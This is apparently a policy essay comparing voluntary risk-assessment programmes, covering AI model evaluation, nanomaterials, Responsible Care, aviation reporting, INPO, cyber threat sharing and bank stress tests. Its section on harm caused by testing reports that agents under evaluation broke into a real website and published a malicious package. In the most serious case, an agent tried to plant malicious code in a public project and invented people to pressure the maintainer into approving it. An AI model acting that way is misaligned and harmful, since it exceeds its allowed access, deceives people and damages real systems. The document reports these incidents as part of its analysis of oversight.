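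The example also leaves out that the firm may be able to fix the fault. If a repair costs 10 and removes the harm, a firm with a bad result can repair the product, sell it for 100 and keep 90. Before the cost of the test, the firm then earns 95 on average if it tests, compared with 80 if it doesn't, so a test that costs less than 15 is worthwhile even under a duty to disclose. The duty therefore discourages testing most when faults are hard to repair. Many faults in AI models are. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that training a model to behave better often changes it only superficially, and that users can still reach its harmful abilities.

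The result also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that buyers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was careless. In the model, every firm takes proper care and none has to pay, so the original result still holds.

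Developers worry that a test report could help persuade a court that they were careless, a risk the model doesn't cover. Suppose a hidden bad result adds 30 to a firm's expected legal costs. Half of all tests give a bad result, so testing costs an extra 15 on average. That is more than the 10 the firm gained from being allowed to hide the result, so it no longer tests under either rule.

A duty to test as well as disclose removes the problem in the example. The firm can't choose to remain ignorant, every product sells for 100 or 60, and no firm gains by staying silent. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly regulate testing, but they doubt that regulators know enough. For example, US rules require mattress makers to test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A law on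 AI testing could likewise name known dangers, but it could hardly specify a test for dangers that nobody has thought of, so a duty to disclose could still discourage risk scanning in the way the model describes.

### The reasons companies give

In 2023 NTIA asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. NTIA reported receiving more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from institutions, with roughly 48% of those from industry. Many of the industry comments opposed mandatory audits, which is not the same as opposing participation. TechNet, a trade group, called requiring independent audits premature, and the Business Roundtable wanted companies to assess themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) reported "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit and argued that the field first needed more research, common standards and practitioners.

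The developers were more open to regulation than the trade groups were. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) proposed voluntary commitments on testing before release, and asked how to choose assessors and what standard they should apply. But it also supported licences for the most capable models, with risk assessment before release as a possible condition. Anthropic went further and, despite its warning about trade secrets, wanted the government to require external red teaming before developers release advanced systems. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic also noted that almost everyone with the necessary skills worked at private AI labs.

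By August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum was still reporting a shortage of assessors and a lack of technical standards. According to the Forum, outside evaluators' methods vary in quality, and their results are hard to compare without standards. Repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible if the tests depend on company secrets or on infrastructure that the developer can't safely share.

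These difficulties are real, but developers help cause some of them. Assessors become competent by working with advanced models, and developers decide who may do so. A company that refuses access until there are enough good assessors prolongs the shortage. The Forum's list of obstacles leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, which any company would have to consider, so it probably doesn't include all the reasons developers stay out.

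### When the testing itself causes harm

Developers gained another reason to be careful in the summer of 2026, when models attacked real targets while outsiders were testing them. OpenAI described two such incidents on August 4. In one, the security firm Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but had misconfigured the test environment. A fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site.

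The other incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

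The institute accepts part of the blame. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, some of its instructions wrongly implied that there was no legitimate solution, and it had no real-time monitoring of the tests. However, its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days after the activity began, and staff contained the incident within about an hour.

The incidents Anthropic found also involved an environment from Irregular. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, and neither company realised this. In one case Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the host site removed it. The first incident happened in April, and nobody noticed any of them until Anthropic's review in July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations when it found the first signs of trouble during the review.

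A developer can reasonably see such incidents as a reason not to work with outsiders, since its model causes the harm and people will associate that harm with its name. But they are weak evidence that outsiders are more dangerous than the developer's own staff. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal testing, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, whereas the UK institute discovered its incident itself. Outside review also helped uncover another incident. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, and Anthropic (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January.

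### Limits on access and outright refusal

Neither company gave up on outside testing. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of a test, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and decides when testers must stop. Anthropic promised more rigorous checks on its vendors and approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Both companies treated the danger as a reason to set conditions on testing, which seems right. If an evaluator can't contain a model that is good at hacking, the developer should refuse that test until the evaluator can. It could still let the evaluator read documents and old transcripts, since that doesn't require running the model.

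Trade secrets also justify limiting assessors' access more easily than refusing an assessment. Commenters suggested to NTIA that auditors could ask specific questions without receiving all the underlying data, and METR's investigators worked under a similar limit at OpenAI. Such limits make an assessment less independent, so a developer should have to explain which secret each one protects. The shortage of standards should make assessors modest in their conclusions, but it doesn't justify keeping them out. A small company could be excused from a long audit because of its cost, but a leading developer hardly could.

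External assessment can delay a release, and a developer that accepts the delay alone may lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. It would lose much less if all of its rivals had to wait too, which is one argument for making assessment mandatory.

A company might refuse external assessment because it fears publicity and lawsuits. That gives the public no reason to accept the refusal, because the findings that would embarrass the company are often the ones outsiders need. But the company's concern also matters to the public, because companies will look for problems less if courts and newspapers mainly punish those that look hardest. A safe harbour could reduce the risk of punishment without restricting what assessors may see.

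The hardest case is a developer that suspends hacking tests by outside evaluators after an incident and sets no date for resuming them. It may have good reason to stop, as Anthropic did with its own tests in July. But the evaluators need to know what they must fix, and if the developer won't tell them, the suspension amounts to a refusal to be tested.

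## Chemicals and nanomaterials: voluntary programmes with little behind them

Chemical companies had the same reasons to stay out of risk assessment long before AI developers did. Regulators and trade associations have asked them several times since the late 1980s to report voluntarily on their own risks, and enough time has passed to see how many did.

Voluntary programmes give firms different reasons to take part. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), who study pollution programmes, describe some in which regulators offer rewards, threaten penalties or do both. Under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, for example, a certified firm can in effect delay inspections and possible fines. Industries start other programmes to improve their image, often after a disaster.

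A voluntary programme gives firms little incentive to take part if they gain hardly anything by joining and lose hardly anything by refusing. A regulator may warn that it will regulate the whole industry if too few firms join. This puts little pressure on any one firm if the new rules would apply to firms that joined as well as those that refused, because joining helps a firm avoid the rules only if its own decision determines whether enough firms join.

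### The Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program

Nanoscale materials have structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). At that size, a familiar chemical can become stronger, lighter or more reactive, and may also become harmful in unfamiliar ways. In January 2008, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked everyone who made, imported, processed or used such materials to join a voluntary programme to gather information about them. Firms in the basic part would submit what they already knew about a material's properties, hazards, uses and safety precautions, preferably within six months. Firms in the in-depth part would sponsor new tests.

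To recruit participants, EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff spoke at over 30 meetings, but it had little to offer. In its notice, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), the agency promised to acknowledge participants on its website and said that they might receive feedback. Some commenters had asked it to excuse participants from future reporting rules, or to let them file overdue legal notices without penalty. EPA refused both requests.

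Joining also took work and could expose companies to enforcement. WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008), a law firm's advice to companies, cites EPA's estimate of 150 hours of work per material. It warns that a submission could reveal violations, such as making a new chemical without notifying the agency. EPA's enforcement lawyers had attended the last public meeting on the programme, and WilmerHale suggested that firms audit themselves before submitting anything. The warning was justified, as EPA later said that one benefit of the programme was helping it find several companies that owed it notices about carbon nanotubes and similar materials.

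WilmerHale still thought the industry as a whole should want high participation, because low participation might lead to compulsory reporting. EPA had said the early submissions would influence that decision. But it had also ruled out exempting participants, so the 150 hours a firm spent would mostly benefit its competitors, by slightly improving everyone's chance of avoiding a rule. This is the same free-riding problem as before, with about 600 firms instead of five.

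According to WilmerHale, EPA expected 25–50% of those 600 firms (150 to 300) to take part. By the July deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had done so. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) lists 29 participants as of December 8, and seven more that had promised to submit something. Twenty-nine is just under 5% of the 600 firms and roughly a tenth to a fifth of the number EPA expected. The true share may be slightly higher, because at least two of the 29 were trade associations with members of their own.

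Turnout for the basic part looks better when counted by material. EPA's paperwork estimate assumed 240 submissions, normally one per material, and the 29 participants reported on 123 materials. It also assumed 15 submissions to the in-depth part, but only four companies joined, all of them working with carbon nanotubes or carbon nanoparticles. BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric took part in the basic part, but none signed up to sponsor new tests.

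Most submissions described the material, its uses and the company's precautions, but very few included toxicity studies. EPA compared the submissions with a sales database and an inventory of consumer products, and estimated that firms had not reported about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market. This figure is rough, because neither list was designed for this purpose and the inventory relied on manufacturers' own claims. EPA also could not tell whether the participants had reported all their materials.

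### Success or wasted time?

EPA concluded that the programme "can be considered successful". In less than a year, the agency had learned things it would not otherwise have known, and the submissions covered 12 of the 14 materials that an international testing programme had chosen as representative.

The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, replied within days. In *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), the group's scientist Richard Denison accused EPA of having "squandered precious time". Denison had sat on the committee that advised EPA about nanomaterials, and he pointed out that more than three years earlier it had urged the agency to start preparing compulsory measures alongside the voluntary programme.

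EPA defends the programme by comparing it with having no programme at all, and by that standard it did gain something. But the advisory committee had proposed criteria in 2005, beginning with the rate of participation and the amount and quality of the information. Participation was poor, and the programme produced little information about hazards, which was the main reason for asking. EPA conceded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". The programme was useful as a quick survey of what some companies were making, but it failed as a way to find out whether the materials were dangerous.

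EPA eventually wrote a binding rule, which it proposed in April 2015 and issued in January 2017. *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule on Same Date* (2018), a law firm article, gives August 14, 2017 as the date it took effect. The rule requires companies to report once on what they already know about exposure, health and safety, much as the basic programme had asked them to. A firm that ignored the request in January 2008 therefore had more than nine years before this rule applied to it, so any firm that had dismissed the threat of regulation was about right.

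The British government had tried the same approach earlier, with even less success. Its voluntary scheme opened in September 2006 and received nine submissions in its first 16 months, according to WilmerHale. By December 2008 it had 11, two of them from academics. Since 2013, France has instead required companies to declare each year any nanoscale substance they make, import or distribute in quantities of 100 grams or more.

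### A threat aimed at individual chemicals

EPA had done much better with an earlier request. In 1998 it found that 43% of the chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year had no public data on basic toxicity, and only 7% had a full set. The agency launched the High Production Volume Challenge, in which companies "sponsored" their chemicals. A sponsor would publish summaries of the existing data, propose how to fill the gaps and then deliver a complete set.

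EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* reported that 2,222 chemicals, about 87% of those eligible, had sponsors by mid-2004. The other 330, which EPA called orphans, had none. Companies already had much of the missing information in their files, and sponsors released more than 6,800 studies that had not been public before, 59% of all the existing data they submitted.

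The Challenge had a more specific threat behind it than the nanomaterials programme did. EPA was preparing a rule that would require companies to test their chemicals, and it promised to leave out any chemical whose sponsor made a full commitment in time. A company could therefore keep its own product out of the rule by signing up, whatever its competitors did. Sponsors also had more freedom than the rule would have allowed. For instance, they could group similar chemicals and use data on one to fill gaps for another.

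The threat does not explain the whole difference between the two rates. They are not directly comparable, because the 87% is a share of chemicals and the 5% is a share of firms. The Challenge also dealt with established products, and the industry's main trade association helped launch it. But the difference is large, and each company's incentive differed between the two programmes in the way one would expect.

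Companies did better at sponsoring chemicals than at delivering the data. In June 2004, Denison still called the Challenge "incredibly successful" in Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004). Three years later, *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison, 2007) gave EPA a C-minus and the industry a D, with a B-plus for sponsoring chemicals and an F for finishing the work. Sponsors were due to deliver all their final data by the end of 2004, but by July 2007 more than a fifth of the sponsored chemicals lacked even a first submission, and a third of those with a first submission still had no final data set. This pattern fits the incentive, since the commitment kept a chemical out of the rule well before any data arrived.

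The makers of orphan chemicals also faced little pressure to test them. By 2007 EPA had issued test rules for only 16 of the 265 orphans that remained. Before it could order a test, the law required it to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts of it could reach people or the environment. That is hard to do without the data the test would provide. In January 2012, more than 13 years after the programme's launch, the rule for the last 45 orphans was still only a proposal (Denison and Tracy, 2012).

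The lack of a sponsor for a chemical did not always mean that its manufacturer was reluctant. Environmental Defense (2004) looked at 532 unsponsored chemicals and found that companies had probably stopped making or importing half of them in such large amounts. A simple count would likewise make an AI developer look worse than it deserves if it declined to have an obsolete model tested.

### Responsible Care and the firms that join for cover

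In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with its own programme, Responsible Care. All members had to adopt its codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce pollution but not by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the end of the 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

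King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked using the emissions reports that US law requires from factories. Their data cover 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, owned by about 1,500 firms, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one. They also estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year. A plant's score depends on its weighted emissions minus this expected amount. A firm's score is the average for its plants, with large plants counting for more, and a falling score means the firm is improving.

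Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. A second analysis, which allowed for fixed differences between firms, found no significant effect, but it relied on only the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to conclude that the programme made members worse, but are more confident that it didn't make them better. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the same decade, so a member could report real reductions that the programme had not caused.

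Members also polluted more than other firms of their size and industry. King and Lenox suspect adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the firms with the most to hide. For example, if membership costs 2 a year in paperwork and protects a firm from some protests and lawsuits, a clean firm that expects to save 1 stays out, while a dirty firm that expects to save 5 joins. If members had to clean up first, at a cost of 10, the dirty firm would stay out too. The problem therefore arises because membership is cheap and outsiders can't see how members perform. A related problem is moral hazard, in which a firm makes less effort after joining because membership protects it.

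The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than the theory. Dirty firms may instead join because they have the most to learn, although in that case they should have improved faster. Most members already belonged to the trade association when it adopted Responsible Care, so they did not join for the programme. The firms that joined later were not noticeably dirtier than existing members.

Later findings are more mixed. In an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise King and Lenox for relying on noisy production figures and not properly accounting for which firms join. They look instead for pressures that affect a firm's membership but not the plant they are studying. For example, local politics in New Jersey might push Dow towards joining, but shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If that plant's emissions then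 change, membership is the likely cause.

Using this method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimate in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In the draft's uncorrected figures, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members and only 2.6% among other firms, which would make the programme look effective.

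The same two researchers found that Responsible Care prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that it reduced them by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A second method, which pairs members with similar non-members, gives a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. Accidents may differ from pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while ordinary emissions mostly harm other people and attract less attention. A weak voluntary programme may work best where firms already have their own good reasons to act.

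In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members' facilities with others from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no significant effect on emissions. The certifiers may have been checking plans rather than results. If a code only requires a company to have a plan for reducing waste, an honest auditor can certify a company that hasn't reduced its waste.

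### From hundreds of firms to a handful of developers

AI developers, like chemical companies, know things about their products that outsiders don't, and they take a risk by sharing them. Chemical companies held thousands of unpublished toxicity studies, which outsiders learned of only when the companies had a reason to publish. The companies handed over descriptions of their products far more readily than evidence of harm. An AI developer could do the same by publishing its safety procedures and avoiding new outside tests. The developer that the public trusts least may have the most to gain from a badge. A safety pledge without measurable targets would be as easy to sign as the Responsible Care codes.

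Far fewer companies train the most advanced AI models than worked with nanoscale materials. EPA couldn't list all the nanomaterial firms, so nobody noticed when one failed to reply. There are so few leading AI developers that journalists, customers and governments can name the ones that refuse. Free-riding may also be less of a problem. The economist Mancur Olson, whose work King and Lenox draw on, argued that in a small group one member may value a shared benefit enough to pay for it alone. In the earlier example of a test that costs 10, a developer that stood to gain 12 would run it even if the others paid nothing.

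But each refusal by an AI developer does more damage. Reports from 90% of nanomaterial firms would have given EPA a good picture of the industry, but even if four out of five AI developers cooperate, the fifth may have the most dangerous model. Outsiders are also less able to make up for a refusal. EPA sponsored its own tests of carbon nanotubes and silver nanoparticles, but outsiders need the developer's help to test a model that has never left the company.

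Late data is also less useful for AI than for chemicals. Many of the chemicals in the Challenge stayed in production for years, so data that arrived three years late could still protect people. An AI developer that took three years to deliver a test report would probably be describing a model it had long since replaced.

It would also be much harder to tell whether a voluntary AI programme had worked. King and Lenox could check the members of Responsible Care only because the law made every large chemical plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. They note that in many industries such a study "would be almost impossible". Because there are so few AI developers, researchers would have few non-members to compare with members, and they would still need data on harm from outside the programme.

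## Aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and banking: participation with protection or pressure

The EPA asked nanomaterial firms for information and offered them almost nothing in return. Some other voluntary programmes protect firms that take part or put pressure on those that refuse. A participant might avoid a fine or a lawsuit, for example, while a firm that refuses might pay more for insurance.

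As with EPA's deal for high-volume chemicals, such an incentive works only if it depends on what each firm does.

### Aviation: a waiver for people who report their mistakes

The investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in US aviation were not sharing what they knew about hazards, according to AOPA's guide for pilots, *NASA ASRS Reports*. The next year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report safety problems voluntarily. But a pilot who reported a mistake was admitting it to an agency that could fine them or suspend their licence.

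The FAA therefore had NASA collect the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System. Anyone, including pilots, mechanics and cabin crew, can send NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA stamps the strip of the form that has the sender's name and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It also deletes details that could identify other people in the account, then publishes what it learns. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, and it states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

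The FAA may still learn of the same mistake in another way, for example from an air traffic controller. It can then record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
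- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

A pilot who misreads a chart and strays into closed airspace can therefore keep flying, but one who enters it on purpose gets no protection. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names included.

The 10-day limit matters because a pilot often has to decide whether to report before learning if the FAA noticed the violation. AOPA observes that pilots often file reports to qualify for the waiver, so the system doesn't depend on public spirit. NASA has received well over a million reports since 1976.

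Many airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which employees report safety problems to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually a union. The committee knows who made the mistake, so it can arrange retraining or ask further questions. This is harder with reports sent to NASA once it has removed the names. The FAA generally doesn't seek penalties over reports the committee accepts. The committee won't accept reports that involve crimes, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, and employees who intentionally disregard safety also lose protection.

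The best criticism of these systems is that the number of reports doesn't show how common a danger is. If reports of near collisions double, there may be twice as many near collisions, or pilots may be reporting more of them. The waiver probably also skews the reports towards broken rules, because pilots who notice a hazard without breaking a rule have no penalty to avoid. The reports are good for discovering hazards, which is what risk scanning needs, but poor for measuring whether flying has become safer.

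Immunity also lets some careless people escape punishment. Congress held hearings in 1979 on a proposal to cut it back, which opponents said would harm safety. The current conditions limit how often a pilot can escape punishment, since a pilot can't rely on the waiver again for five years after the FAA finds a violation.

### Nuclear power: inspections by other utilities

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US electricity companies responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. INPO describes its work in its own chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a report by the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member,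 and there are now 22 member companies.

INPO conducts a full review of each plant about every two years with a team of 18 to 25 experts, some on loan from other utilities. Smaller teams visit between reviews. Inspectors watch staff at work, including control-room crews handling simulated emergencies, and compare the plant with standards that often go beyond the law. INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5, and the utility's chief executive hears the results in person.

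These inspections take a lot of money and skilled labour. INPO has about 375 staff, counting those on loan, and expected utilities to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Its budget is about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues. This works out to roughly $5 million per member, which is similar to the rough estimates of what the deepest AI audits cost.

Members may not share INPO's reports with outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and they are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO argues that staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could misuse what they said. But it does send the reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer. The results affect what members pay for insurance, so a bad review can cost a utility money even though the public never sees it.

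A utility that doesn't fix its problems faces pressure from INPO's chief executive, then possibly a meeting with its own board, and finally suspension. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had dealt with specific safety problems.

INPO is a hard case for the definition of a voluntary programme. Devanney, a blogger very critical of the NRC, points out that no law created INPO, but thinks a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get. The NRC requires reactor owners to carry insurance, so if Devanney is right, insurers' private decisions make INPO membership almost a legal requirement. Membership is still an induced choice because refusing to join is not itself illegal, though a utility would be unwise to refuse.

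### Why utilities care about one another's accidents

An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the other reactor owners also have to help pay if the damage exceeds the plant's own liability insurance. Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made utilities realise they were in effect insuring one another.

Sharing accident costs can give utilities a financial reason to pay for reviews of each other's plants. In a simplified example, five utilities split the cost of any accident equally, and an accident costs 100. A review that costs 3 would make an accident at one plant less likely by 5 percentage points, saving the group 5 on average, or 1 for each utility. The four utilities that don't own the plant would save 4 between them, so they would gain by paying for the review themselves. If the owner had to bear the whole cost of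 an accident, the review would save the other four nothing.

Splitting the cost also reduces the owner's saving from 5 to 1, which weakens its reason to be careful. The others then need to inspect the plant even more.

### Does peer review make reactors safer?

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that US reactors went from running about 60% of the time to more than 90%. By the end of 2024, INPO put the typical plant's figure above 93%, with radiation doses and workplace accidents near record lows.

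It's hard to know how much of this improvement INPO caused. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's trade association, also credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent regulator and the NRC's greater focus on the largest risks. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but they can't do the same for INPO because every US nuclear utility belongs to it. Utilities also earn more when their reactors run longer, so they might have improved this figure without INPO.

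Peer review has missed some problems, or at least failed to prevent them. INPO had been inspecting plants for more than 20 years when it began a special inspection programme in 2003, after leaks had corroded reactor parts at several plants. Emergency shutdowns also rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows.

The secrecy is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to copy INPO. The insurer receives a review's conclusions and can act on them, so for the insurer the review works much like an audit. People who live near a plant get no such assurance and have to rely on the NRC.

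The NRC does its own inspections and can take enforcement action. If INPO discovers that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the utility to report the violation, and if the utility doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. INPO therefore keeps poor performance secret, but not lawbreaking. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission wanted the oil industry to create a similar body. *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary of the commission's report for the rail industry, stresses that the commission wanted this body to supplement government regulation. Because INPO works alongside a regulator, its record is weak evidence for what peer review could achieve without one.

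### Cybersecurity: protection without much sharing

When hackers attack one company, a prompt warning can protect others. But a company that shares details of an attack might reveal customers' personal data or give someone grounds to sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from liability for sharing such information if they follow set procedures, including removing personal data unrelated to the threat.

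In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets computers exchange warnings about cyber threats, such as an internet address that hackers are using. Companies and government agencies can receive warnings, send their own, or both. The programme offers legal protection and has almost no penalty for staying out, so it is a good test of whether protection alone is enough to encourage participation.

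The department's inspector general (DHS OIG) has reviewed the programme several times. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only 2 of 188 participants shared any warnings in 2017 and 9 of 252 did in 2018, while the rest only received them.

Free-riding explains much of this, because legal protection lowered the cost of sharing warnings without giving companies a reason to share them. Suppose that sharing a warning costs a company $2,000 in staff time and $3,000 in legal risk. The law can remove the $3,000, but the company still loses $2,000 by sharing, and it receives everyone else's warnings whether or not it shares its own.

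The warnings were also not very useful. Of 17 participants who gave feedback, 11 complained that the warnings lacked the context needed to decide what to do, and 5 called the programme effective or helpful. Poor staffing made things worse. The programme had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018, and its manager spent half her time on it in the first year and a fifth in the second. A service with few contributors has little to offer, which can give others less reason to join or contribute.

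Participation peaked in 2020 and then collapsed, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants | Of which outside the federal government | Warnings and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
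| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of warnings is a poor measure of success. It fell in 2022 largely because one federal agency stopped contributing about nine million warnings, and recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity company joined. That company then supplied 89% of the warnings in the collection open to all participants. An earlier review, DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), could not confirm the count for 2020.

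Other evidence is more favorable to the law. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which covers seven departments and offices, concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. It considers all the ways they exchange information, including emails and meetings. Companies can also share through industry groups, so a company that sends nothing to the automated service may still be warning others. The inspector general asked 135 participants to answer questions for the 2025 review, and ten did. They found the service useful, but those who value a service are probably more likely to reply.

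Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the legal protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). It currently depends on a stopgap that expires on December 11, 2026. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, chair of the responsible committee, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on free speech. A company that might lose its protection within weeks has less reason to build a system for sharing threat information.

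The programme's record therefore shows that protection isn't enough to get companies to share, though some might share even less without it. A better scheme could require participants to contribute warnings before they receive other people's, although some would then send worthless warnings to qualify.

### Banking: a stress test for firms the Bank can't compel

A central bank runs a stress test by describing an imaginary crisis and asking banks how they would cope. This can miss dangers that arise when many firms react at once. For example, a fund might plan to survive a crisis by borrowing from a bank that plans to lend less. Each plan looks sensible on its own, so someone has to compare them to find the conflict.

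The Bank of England designed its system-wide exploratory scenarios to make this comparison. It launched the first in June 2023, according to its *System-wide exploratory scenario*, and sent participants details of the imaginary crisis that November. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds. The Bank regulates only some of them. The final report, in November 2024, found a mismatch that no single firm could have discovered from its own records. Much as in the example, some funds expected more short-term loans than banks were willing to give them.

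The second exercise covers private markets, where investment firms buy or lend to companies without using public stock and bond markets. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* explains that these markets have grown a great deal and have never faced a major economic downturn at their present size. The Bank can't compel private equity and investment funds to take part, because it doesn't regulate them. Apollo Global Management, Bain Capital, Blackstone, Carlyle and CVC still agreed to join, according to PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets*.

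The terms make joining fairly safe. AIMA, a trade association for investment funds, told its members that the Bank would publish only combined results, with no information about individual firms. Participants answer in two rounds and get feedback. The exercise will also help shape future policy, so firms that join can explain how their business works before the authorities decide whether it needs new rules. Refusing is probably uncomfortable because the Bank regulates many of the banks that lend to these firms, although nobody has announced a penalty.

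The Bank of England launched its private markets stress test in December 2025 and sent out the scenario, a severe five-year global recession, in June 2026, according to its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). It plans to publish the final report in early 2027. The industry has welcomed the exercise. In AIMA's *Bank of England publishes scenario for private markets stress test* (2026), its private credit arm called the exercise "a positive and necessary contribution" to the debate on financial stability. The Bank has shown that it can recruit firms it doesn't regulate, but not yet that it can learn something important about private markets from them.

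Firms may also be wrong about what they would do in a crisis, or describe a more responsible plan than they would follow. The firms that stayed out may be weaker than those that joined. Because the Bank publishes only combined results, investors can't use them to avoid a badly run firm. The exercise is meant to find risks that nobody has noticed, not to audit the participants.

### What made people take part

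| Programme | Reward | Cost of refusing | Who sees the findings | Shared fate after one accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Waiver of fines and suspensions | Loss of the waiver | Everyone, but without names | Weak for an individual pilot |
| INPO | Expert advice; lower insurance costs for good results | Trouble with insurers and other utilities | The utility, INPO and the insurer | Strong: shared costs and reputation |
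| Automated Indicator Sharing | Legal protection for those who share | Almost none; companies that don't share still get warnings | Participants, without irrelevant personal data | Weak: a hacked company's rivals may even gain customers |
| Bank of England exercises | Feedback and a chance to inform policy | No formal penalty; perhaps more suspicion from regulators | The Bank sees each firm's answers; the public sees combined results | Strong in a crisis, when losses spread |

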